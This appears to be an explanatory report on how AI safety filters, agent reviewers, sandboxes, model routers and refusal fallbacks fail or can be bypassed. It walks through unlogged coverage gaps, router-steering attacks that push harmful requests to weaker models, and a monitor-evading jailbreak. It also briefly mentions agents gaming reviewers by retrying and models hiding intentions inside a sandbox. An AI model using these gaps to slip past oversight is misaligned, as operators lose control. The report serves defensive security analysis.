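AISIX, another gateway, has changed how it applies its fail-open setting. Its keyword and personal-data filters run inside the gateway and never call an outside service, so earlier versions ignored the setting on them. Newer versions apply it when the gateway cannot read the content it is supposed to check. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, a keyword filter that already has the setting turned on will start letting unreadable requests through as soon as the operator upgrades. Filters that do call an outside service failed open by default before version 0.11.0 and have failed closed by default since then. The same configuration file can therefore produce different policies under different versions, and an operator who wants to be sure how a filter will fail has to cut it off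 in a test.

The plugin in cdot65's guide can scan every message or scan only when the model triggers it. It can also fail closed, which means blocking requests after a failed scan. The plugin reports an error if an operator combines failing closed with model-triggered scans. During an outage, the model might not trigger a scan, so no scan would fail and the plugin would not block the request.

### Traffic that no filter covers

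A fail-closed setting only matters once the software tries to run a check. Traffic outside a filter's coverage gets through under any setting.

The AISIX gateway screens chat messages and many other kinds of request, but not uploads and downloads through its file routes. A sentence that a filter would block in a chat message therefore passes unchecked in an uploaded file, even if the operator has set that filter to fail closed. *Guardrail Behavior* recommends screening files before they reach the gateway. Similarly, Microsoft doesn't apply Azure's content filter to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

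Other gaps come from configuration. In LiteLLM, an application has to name the Vigil Guard filter in each request unless the operator has set it to run by default, so an application that omits the name sends its traffic unscreened. In AISIX, an operator has to attach each filter to something, such as a model, a team or an access key. Deleting a model also deletes its filter attachments. A filter with no attachments checks nothing, but the gateway accepts this as valid and logs a single warning.

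Routing can also cause a filter to be skipped. AISIX lets an operator put several models into a group, so that applications send requests to the group and the gateway picks a model. A filter attached to one model runs when an application requests that model by name, but not when the gateway picks it from the group. To cover both cases, the operator has to attach the filter to the group as well, or to the whole environment.

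Coverage can also shrink over time. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AISIX used to scan that text on three kinds of route, more or less by accident. It now deliberately skips the reasoning on all three, so a forbidden term that appears only there no longer blocks the response.

Records are much better at showing failed checks than missing ones, as these cases illustrate.

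| Case | What happened to the check | What the records show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's filter is down or late | It failed | An error object in the response | Microsoft |
| A circuit breaker has opened | It failed repeatedly, then stopped | One log entry when the bypass begins and one when it ends | cdot65 |
| An AISIX filter fails open | It failed | A "bypass reason", such as a timeout | *Guardrail Behavior* |
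| An answer overflows AISIX's buffer, and the operator has chosen to release such answers | It did not finish | No bypass reason | *Guardrail Behavior* |
| A file passes through AISIX | Nobody attempted it | Empty filter fields | *Guardrail Behavior* |
| Model Armor is absent from the region | The server skipped it | Nothing | Google Cloud |

Software can log a check that fails, but a check that was never attempted produces no event to log, so the request's record looks the same as one with nothing to report. In AISIX, an empty bypass field may mean that a filter checked everything or that no filter was involved.

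Penserai counts every filter error, whether the gateway then blocks or allows the action, so the count measures the filter's reliability rather than the number of unscreened actions. To find traffic that no filter covers, an operator has to compare the requests that reached a model with those that a filter examined.

### When an agent's reviewer is unavailable

A chat filter that fails open may let a user see text he shouldn't, but a check on an agent's commands that fails open may let the agent delete a database. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, from November 2026, advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each tool call before it runs and to "fail closed when review is unavailable". Developers have to build this review themselves because it is separate from OpenAI's own model safeguards.

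OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows the same rule. Users can have a second agent review any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the operating system's limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach. The action does not run if Codex cannot build the reviewer's prompt, complete the review or read the verdict, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It also doesn't run if the review times out, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the main agent not to treat a timeout as proof that the action is unsafe.

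Claude Code also refuses to run an action without a verdict. Anthropic lists ordinary causes for a missing verdict. The review may time out, or a company's own gateway may cut short or rewrite the response so that Claude Code cannot read it. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, the program can stop the turn. A separate safety check also sometimes prevents a verdict by refusing the requests that Claude Code sends to its classifier, presumably because they describe the risky action under review. Claude Code then blocks the action but leaves it off the list of actions that the user can approve for a retry.

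If auto mode is entirely unavailable, for instance because Anthropic has turned it off on its servers, a new session starts in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions herself. This fallback is stricter than auto mode in principle, but it depends on a person who may have got out of the habit of reviewing actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for four paid plans, so many users no longer approve each action.

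*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer than without it. The paper also warns that users who face constant prompts approve commands they don't understand or switch to a mode with no restrictions. Users could do either if every decision in a session were suddenly handed back to them.

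Codex also has a circuit breaker, but it stops the agent when it trips, whereas the one for Prisma AIRS lets everything through. Codex's breaker counts the reviewer's denials rather than failed checks, and it ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Trębacz and colleagues explain that this makes it harder for the agent to game the reviewer by trying repeatedly.

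### When a sandbox cannot start

Coding agents' sandboxes are less strict about failure than the agents' reviewers are. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user has turned it on but it cannot start, because a required package is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code runs commands without it. Anthropic described this behaviour in October 2026, along with a setting, failIfUnavailable, that makes Claude Code exit instead. In May, Anthropic's documentation also mentioned a warning before commands ran unsandboxed. Permission rules are separate, so the user or the classifier may still review a command, but nothing confines the command once it runs.

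On Linux, the sandbox relies on two programs that users may have to install themselves, so it is easy to miss one. One of them, bubblewrap, isolates a command from the rest of the machine, but the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later blocks this until an administrator adds an exception.

Even when the sandbox is working, Claude may retry a failed command outside it. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. In auto mode, the classifier judges it, and in the mode that skips permission checks, it runs without a prompt. An administrator can turn these retries off, but commands can still run unsandboxed if the sandbox never started, so Anthropic tells administrators who want to prevent that to use failIfUnavailable as well.

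OpenAI's *Sandbox*, from June 2026, explains that if the sandboxing tool bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex falls back on a helper that comes with the program. The helper needs an operating system feature that some Linux distributions restrict. Codex warns users at startup if bubblewrap is missing or if the helper cannot use that feature.

When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor, another coding tool, falls back to a list of approved commands. Users see the message *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, which is also the title of a thread on Cursor's forum. A reply there explains that users can still approve commands in this mode, but without full isolation. The list controls which commands start, while a sandbox limits what they can do afterwards. The list would allow an approved command that runs a malicious script, but a sandbox might stop the script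 from doing harm.

In early 2026, several users reported that the message appeared in Cursor's command-line program while the sandbox seemed to work in the editor on the same machine. One of them said he couldn't tell whether the editor's sandbox was working or the editor had fallen back without showing the message.

### What agents' safety layers leave out

Sandboxes and reviewers also don't cover everything. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer directly. The program's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do MCP servers on the user's machine. Claude Code's classifier doesn't review most file reads or most edits in the project's folder.

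The reviewer in Codex looks only at actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. This is efficient, but it makes the reviewer's coverage depend on the sandbox. If an agent with similar rules lost its sandbox and still sent only the same 720 actions for review, nearly 93% of its actions would run with neither a sandbox nor review.

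Even a reviewer that works perfectly can miss harm that an agent does inside its sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model hiding its intentions could act there, and they call for other kinds of monitoring to cover that risk. Monitoring can also have gaps, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists staged attacks and audits of internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates and improves its monitors.

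## Can a request be steered to a weaker or older model?

Even when every filter works, a user's protection depends on which model answers, because models differ in what they refuse. In many services, a router chooses the model. Unless a safety filter has flagged the request, the router bases its choice mostly on how difficult the request looks.

### How a router chooses

Routers exist mainly to save money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses prices typical of September 2026. The most capable models cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $30 for the same amount of output, while small models cost $0.20 and $1.20. The small models are 25 times cheaper and handle most everyday requests about as well.

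In the usual two-model design, a small classifier gives each request x a score S(x), and the operator sets a threshold τ. The expensive model answers if S(x) ≥ τ, and the cheap one does otherwise. In RouteLLM, a widely used family of open-source routers, the score is the estimated probability that the expensive model would give the better answer.

In an example from *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for the capital of France, and a RouteLLM router scores the request at 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper model. Mixtral answers when the threshold is 0.5, but GPT-4 would answer if the operator lowered it to 0.3.

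The saving depends on the price ratio ρ and the share φ of requests that go to the expensive model. Compared with using the expensive model for everything, the bill falls by a factor of

ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

With ρ = 25, sending 5% of requests to the expensive model cuts the bill by a factor of about 11, and sending 2% cuts it by a factor of about 17. Operators therefore have a good reason to set the threshold high. But the formula assumes that requests cost about the same to process. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if the hardest 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor drops from 17 to about 1.5.

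Another design, the cascade, lets the cheap model answer first and sends the request to a more careful model only if the answer fails a check. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that such a check validates only what its designers built it to detect. If it tests for complete, well-formed answers, a fluent answer to a harmful request would presumably pass, and the more careful model would never receive the request.

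### Why the router is exposed

Unlike an attacker on TLS, someone who wants to influence a router only has to change the wording of a request, because the router relies mainly on that text to choose a model. In the example above, any wording that raised the score by 0.14 would send the request to GPT-4. If a request scored just above the threshold, wording that lowered its score slightly would send it to Mixtral.

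A router needs to prevent hostile requests from subverting its decisions about which model runs, a property that *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) named "control plane integrity". This is hard to achieve cheaply. A router has to cost much less than the models behind it, or it would use up the savings, so it is usually a far simpler model.

Some routers are also designed to factor in what users ask for. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), the GPT-5 router's choice of model depended partly on the tools a request needed and the user's explicit intent.

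Routing can determine which safety filter checks a request. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, which uses a small filter for most inputs and a larger one only for hard cases. This saves computing power, but only the small filter would check a harmful request that looked easy.

### Harmful requests that reach the weaker model without an attack

In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. They used 50 harmful requests from a standard test set and counted how many went to the stronger model of each pair. They did the same with simple programming problems.

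| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model | Simple programming problems sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (RouteLLM) | 4% | 100% |
| BERT (RouteLLM) | 8% | 100% |
| Causal LLM (RouteLLM) | 48% | 92% |
| Random choice | 50% | 57% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 32% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 30% |

The first two routers sent every programming problem, however easy, to the expensive model and almost every harmful request to the cheap one. Kassem and colleagues conclude that these routers respond more to a request's topic than to its difficulty.

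The open-source routers chose between GPT-4o, the stronger model, and Mistral 7B, the weaker one. Mistral complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones but complied with 60% of those reworded persuasively. The matrix factorization router sent 48 of the 50 plain requests to Mistral, so it would have returned 48 harmful answers, compared with none from GPT-4o alone.

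The commercial results are harder to interpret. A sample of 50 requests cannot produce a rate of 69.3%, so the count behind that figure is unclear. Kassem and colleagues measured compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, so Claude 3 Haiku, the weaker Anthropic model, may have refused most of the harmful requests it received. All these models are now old, and Mistral 7B was unusually compliant.

The routers' training data may explain the pattern. RouteLLM learned partly from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to Mistral, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. One plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that voters tend to mark down refusals, so the router learns that the careful model loses on harmful requests. Kassem and colleagues also suggest that someone who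 can add votes to the training data might create a back door that influences where certain requests go.

A more capable model can be less safe. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 freely downloadable models on nearly 39,000 requests. About half the requests tested security, defined broadly to include bias and privacy as well as harmful requests and planted instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small Cisco model, ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness. A router that selects models only for usefulness may therefore send a harmful request to a larger model that handles it worse.

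The team scored routers on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is the best possible choice every time. The best existing router scored 49 on ordinary requests, 39 on security requests, and 0.3 on security requests from unfamiliar sources, where four other routers did worse than random. The team's own router estimates usefulness and security separately, and it scored 72 on familiar security requests and 47 on unfamiliar ones. It relies on a small classifier to recognise security requests. The classifier caught 99.6% of those from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new ones, which is a weakness because attackers have every reason to write unfamiliar requests.

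Routers built for safety have the same problem. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested one on categories of harm missing from its training data. With 44 models to choose from, the router let through harmful answers to 8.2% of requests, compared with 11.3% for a single model chosen on the same training data. With two to five models to choose from, the difference was between 0.7 and 2.4 percentage points. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, the router sent every test request to the same model that the simpler method chose.

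An operator could therefore get most of the benefit by using one safe model for everything. But the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

Routing helps little against attacks planted in files or web pages, because the router has already chosen the model by the time the agent reads them. Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points on AgentDojo, a test of such attacks that many models already do well on.

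### Attacks that push requests up

Most published attacks on routers push requests towards the expensive model. In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues showed that adding a short, specially chosen text to any request could make several open-source and commercial routers send it to the expensive model, without making the answer worse. The attacker did not need to know how the router worked. Telling the router that a request was complex did not work well.

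Shafran and colleagues suggest two motives. An attacker might want to run up a company's bill, or a customer might want the best model at the price of a service that mostly uses a cheap one. They leave the use of such attacks to evade safety checks for later research.

The attack by Tang and colleagues doesn't require knowledge of the router's design either, but the attacker must first send the router up to 120 requests and note which model answers each one. Many services disclose this so that customers can check their bills. On average across six sets of test questions, the share of requests that went to the expensive model rose from 40% to 89% for RouteLLM's BERT router and from 56% to 95% for its matrix factorization router. For another router, P2L, it rose only from 67% to 74%. Tang and colleagues report the second figure in each pair as the attack's success rate, although it includes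 requests that would have gone to the expensive model anyway.

Steering a request to a stronger model gives the user a more capable model that may also refuse more, so it is not a downgrade. It may still suit someone who wants dangerous help that a weaker model could not give.

### Attacks that push requests down

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that steer requests to a stronger or weaker model on four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. The safety test of steering to the weaker model used 50 harmful questions, each in plain form and in four jailbreak versions, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these 250 prompts, and Mixtral alone to 76%. The table shows the most effective attack on each router.

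| Router | Prompts moved from GPT-4o to Mixtral | Harmful answers without an attack | Harmful answers with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 92.4% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity-weighted | 44.8% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Causal LLM | 35.8% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 23.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

The attack on the matrix factorization router was almost as effective as removing GPT-4o from the service. The attacks worked less well on the other routers, and two of the three methods used on the causal LLM router sent slightly more prompts to GPT-4o than before. The team attributes this to the added text, which tends to make a request look more complex and so works against an attacker who wants the weaker model. Long jailbreaks were also generally harder to reroute than plain questions.

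Routing raised the number of harmful answers even without an attack. GPT-4o alone would have given harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, but the routed systems did so for between 40% and 45%. Each threshold was set to send about half the prompts to each model. A random split would have produced about 43%, so the routers were hardly better than chance at keeping dangerous prompts away from Mixtral.

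In a real service, more than half of the harmful prompts might go to the weaker model, Mixtral. The BERT and matrix factorization routers typically scored the harmful prompts lower than any of the team's three sets of ordinary questions, so a threshold chosen for ordinary traffic would have sent most of the harmful prompts to Mixtral. This fits what Kassem and colleagues found with the same two types of router.

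In August 2025 the security firm Adversa AI claimed that users could steer GPT-5's router to an older, less safe model, according to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*. The firm inferred the switch from inconsistent replies, but a single model can also answer inconsistently, so this does not establish which model wrote them. Tang and colleagues note that outsiders cannot observe GPT-5's routing decisions.

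### A filter in front of the router

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also built a defence called RerouteGuard that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons indicate tampering. The check takes about 0.009 seconds.

On test sets with equal numbers of ordinary and tampered requests, RerouteGuard classified 99% to 100% of requests correctly. The paper gives its average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. It classified 96% of genuinely difficult requests correctly, so it would block about one in 25 of the requests that most need the strong model.

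Existing defences did much worse. One safety filter flagged nearly all ordinary requests, and another did little better than guessing. Letting four routers vote did not help either, because the same added text fooled most of them.

Attackers who knew RerouteGuard's internal workings and designed their text to avoid detection still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. RerouteGuard was trained and tested on requests pushed up to the strong model, so its accuracy on harmful requests pushed down to the weak model is unknown. It also does nothing about harmful requests that reach the weak model without tampering.

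A simpler protection is a fixed rule that overrides the score. Elbakoury and colleagues say that operators often send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model even when the questions look easy. They add that a target for average quality is a poor substitute for such a rule, because a cheap model could answer 99% of all requests correctly and still fail every question about one kind of drug interaction. An override prevents this if the software recognises the protected topic, but an attacker can try to disguise it.

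### Older models that stay in service

A user who wants an older model may not have to fool a router, because providers often let developers request one by name. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 18 models still in service, including six versions of Claude Opus.

Providers keep legacy models partly because developers have built products around them and need time to test a replacement. Some users also prefer a particular model, and researchers need old models for comparison. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models available.

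There is little direct evidence on how the safeguards of older and newer models from the same company compare. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 gave harmful answers to 35 of the 250 prompts (14%), compared with 26 (10.4%) for the newer GPT-4o. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 190 (76%), so model family mattered far more than age in this test.

A model's age could matter more over longer periods. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, so a weakness discovered later presumably stays in the model. The company can still improve the filters around it.

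Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For instance, it announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. After that date, requests for the model will fail with an error instead of going to another model, just as a connection fails if it requires an old version of TLS that the server has switched off.

The protection covers only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own retirement dates, so a model may stay available there longer. The cloud company DigitalOcean typically supports the two or three latest stable versions of a model and gives 14 days' notice before retiring one. DigitalOcean calls a model "deprecated" when customers can no longer reach it, whereas a model that Anthropic calls deprecated still works. Providers cannot retire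 copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic also keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If it does, it will have to decide which filters to use with them.

### Misrouting by accident

Requests can also be misrouted without an attacker. On 5 August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer texts. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's report, a change on 29 August in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

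About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted during this period. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. A single misrouted request could therefore lead to worse answers for a whole session.

Anthropic deployed its first fixes between 2 and 4 September, about four weeks after the fault appeared, and finished the rest on 18 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems internally. Two other faults had overlapped with this one, and InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the resulting mix of complaints did not point to a single cause.

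The misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4, so they were not switched to a weaker model, and the accounts describe lower quality but don't mention weaker safeguards. Willison, in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the report, quotes its statement that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused the problems, each affecting different users at different times. One was a change to reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company resolved all three by 20 April and that the faults did not affect its API.

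In both cases, users complained because they were getting worse answers. A provider that relies on such complaints would probably miss a user who reaches a less guarded model on purpose.

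## Is it safe to pass a refused request to another model?

Unlike a router, which picks a cheaper model when a request looks easy, a refusal fallback picks a less capable model when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic does this deliberately for its most capable models, and OpenAI did it in its coding agent in early 2026. The second model has looser limits, but both companies rely on it being too weak to cause the harm they feared from the first.

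### From refusal to answer

As Anthropic documented it in November 2026, a refusal fallback on the company's programming interface (API) works like this:

1. A classifier flags the request, or flags the answer while the model is writing it. The API reports a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so software that only watches for errors won't notice.
2. The refusal usually carries a category: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, or general harms.
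3. If Anthropic recommends a fallback model for that category, the API runs the same request on it. Otherwise the refusal stands.
4. The fallback model's own safeguards apply. If they also block the request, the developer receives the second refusal.
5. If the fallback model answers, the response names it. A marker at the point of handover records which model declined and in which category.
6. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model.

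Anthropic calls the last step sticky routing. The API stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the conversation so far, with the name of the model that answered. This is meant to save money and time, because a conversation with a flagged message would probably trip the classifier again at every turn. It isn't a safeguard. The API may try the primary model again at any time, and the weaker model also answers harmless follow-up questions.

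Overload doesn't trigger this kind of fallback, so an attacker can't use it to push other API customers onto Opus by flooding Fable with requests. If the fallback model is too busy to take a refused request, the refusal stands and the API returns the name of a model that the developer can try directly.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers must ask for the fallback in every request, including those sent by a retry button or a subagent, because no setting covers a whole account. If a developer forgets, a refused request simply stays refused, which is the safer outcome. Developers can also replace Anthropic's recommended fallback with up to three models they choose, but the API accepts only models that Anthropic permits as fallbacks for the primary.

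In Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, switching to a fallback model is on by default. The user sees a notice, and the fallback model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model.

### Where each kind of request goes

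The model that receives a refused request depends on the request's subject and on which model refused it. The table combines information from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 or 5.1 declines | Opus 5.5 declines | Opus 5 declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
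| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No such filter |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Accounts differ | No fallback | No fallback |

"Dual-use" knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The cybersecurity filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 target offensive work, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and hunting for flaws in compiled programs. Users can still have either model scan source code for vulnerabilities.

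Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, kept the two main routes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5 in most Claude applications, and API customers still have to configure the fallback. Fable 5.1 had also kept Fable 5's refusal handling and categories, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

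The safeguard in the row on frontier language models was hidden when it began in June 2026. Anthropic turned it into a visible fallback after an outcry that Willison described.

Anthropic's support article and developer documentation differ on attempts to extract reasoning from Fable. The support article lists them among the requests that may fall back to Opus, while the documentation recommends no fallback and advises changing the prompt. For Opus 5 and 5.5, both describe the block as final. A fallback would make little sense for these requests, because the filter protects the model's reasoning from people who want to train a competing model on it, and a second Claude model would expose its own reasoning instead.

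### How OpenAI has handled similar requests

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judged how risky each one was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the uses of the monitor's results, but doesn't name that model.

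Two other sources identify the fallback model as GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, says the monitor reroutes the whole request to GPT-5.2 when it detects high risk. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a question posted on Hacker News, includes a log from 12 February that lists the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". A single user's log can't establish why the switch happened, but it fits Vaughan's account.

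Users who did a lot of high-risk security work could verify their identity to keep access to the stronger model. OpenAI wanted such a scheme because, as its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains, a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone about to fix them or to exploit them.

With GPT-5.6, in June, OpenAI let users decide whether to use the retry on GPT-5.6 Luna described earlier. OpenAI says that Codex will not silently switch models through this control. A user who waits for the additional check gets the original model's answer if it passes, or a notice that the content can't be shown. The retry is offered before the check has a result, so a user who accepts it is sending a request that hasn't been refused to a model that doesn't have the check.

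OpenAI handles its specialist models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, more strictly. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may suspend access to the model, and requests then return an error. The suspension can cover a whole organisation if the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also get errors on individual requests. OpenAI describes no fallback model for either case. Customers need approval to use these models, so one whose traffic looks suspicious may be misusing access that others don't get.

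### The capability argument

The argument for passing a refused request to a weaker model is that the filter guards against a specific danger, which the weaker model may not pose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else, and that Opus 5 cannot give such a person as much help. If only Fable can give the dangerous help, Opus can answer without providing anything the filter was meant to block, and a student whose harmless question triggered the filter still gets a reply.

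In a TLS downgrade attack, the same password or cookie crosses the weaker connection, so the attacker gets the same secret with less effort. An attacker who exploits a refusal fallback wants the model's help, and a less protected fallback model also gives less useful help.

A second argument is that users can already query the fallback model directly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, points out that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms when Fable 5 came out, and that the practical alternative to an occasional fallback was using Opus all the time. An attacker, too, could have asked Opus in the first place, so the fallback only saves him from resending the request. This holds even if Opus is dangerous, but the problem is then the decision to offer Opus at all. The argument fails wherever the fallback supplies something that a direct request to Opus would not.

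Put together, the arguments make a fallback acceptable on three conditions:

- The fallback model lacks the capability that the filter guards against.
- It has safeguards of its own for the harm that it can still do.
- It gains little from text that the first model has already produced.

### Does the fallback model lack the capability?

For biology, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own assessments. The company judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that Opus 5 was weaker at long, realistic research tasks that might lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 can therefore help a malicious user less than Fable 5 can, but it may still be able to help, so the safety of the fallback depends a good deal on the size of the difference.

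The cybersecurity evidence is more awkward. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that kept the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

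Anthropic used this result to argue that the bypass was minor, because it exposed nothing that only Fable could do. But Opus 4.8 was also Fable's fallback model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work. Unless Opus's own safeguards block the request, the user gets roughly the answer the new classifier was built to prevent.

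Anthropic's filters have a wide "safety margin", so they also block requests that are probably harmless, and the company classes Amazon's examples as routine defensive work. It is fine if Opus can answer requests in this margin, since that is the purpose of the fallback. The capability condition only has to hold for the core tasks the filter guards against, such as chaining several exploits into a working attack. A fair test would therefore compare the two models only on those core tasks, about which the Amazon case provides very little evidence.

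OpenAI published a comparison that comes closer, and it doesn't favour the argument. Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.3-Codex and two earlier models on three kinds of offensive security challenge. These are the average success rates in OpenAI's system card:

| Challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
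| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The model in the Hacker News log has no "codex" in its name, so GPT-5.2 Thinking is probably the closest match. GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three measures. On this evidence, flagged users lost little or no raw capability when they were moved to the fallback model.

OpenAI had other grounds for ranking GPT-5.3-Codex higher. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three internal cyber evaluations, which also cover consistency and end-to-end operations. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. But on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the gap is about one challenge. The company also said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had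 reached the "High" risk level and was treating it that way as a precaution. The benefit of moving people to GPT-5.2 was therefore uncertain too, and it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the switch made a capable attacker much weaker.

### Does it have safeguards of its own?

Anthropic's fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both have safeguards, and those for biology are similar in the two models. OpenAI's measurements suggest something similar about trained behaviour, since GPT-5.2 Thinking followed the company's cyber policy slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

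The second set of safeguards has a harder job than the first because a larger share of the requests reaching the fallback model are harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that the first filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would send the fallback model 90 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Harmful requests would then make up about 1.8% of what the fallback model receives, roughly 18 times their share of all traffic. A provider that tests its fallback model on a typical day's requests will underestimate how often its safeguards will be needed.

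Attackers who can get past the first filter don't need the fallback, because they can already use the stronger model. In about ten hours, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute developed a single message that could get past OpenAI's monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. With up to 200 tries, it worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. The fallback matters for less skilled attackers, whose requests the filter does catch. Even moderately good safeguards on the second model may be enough to stop them.

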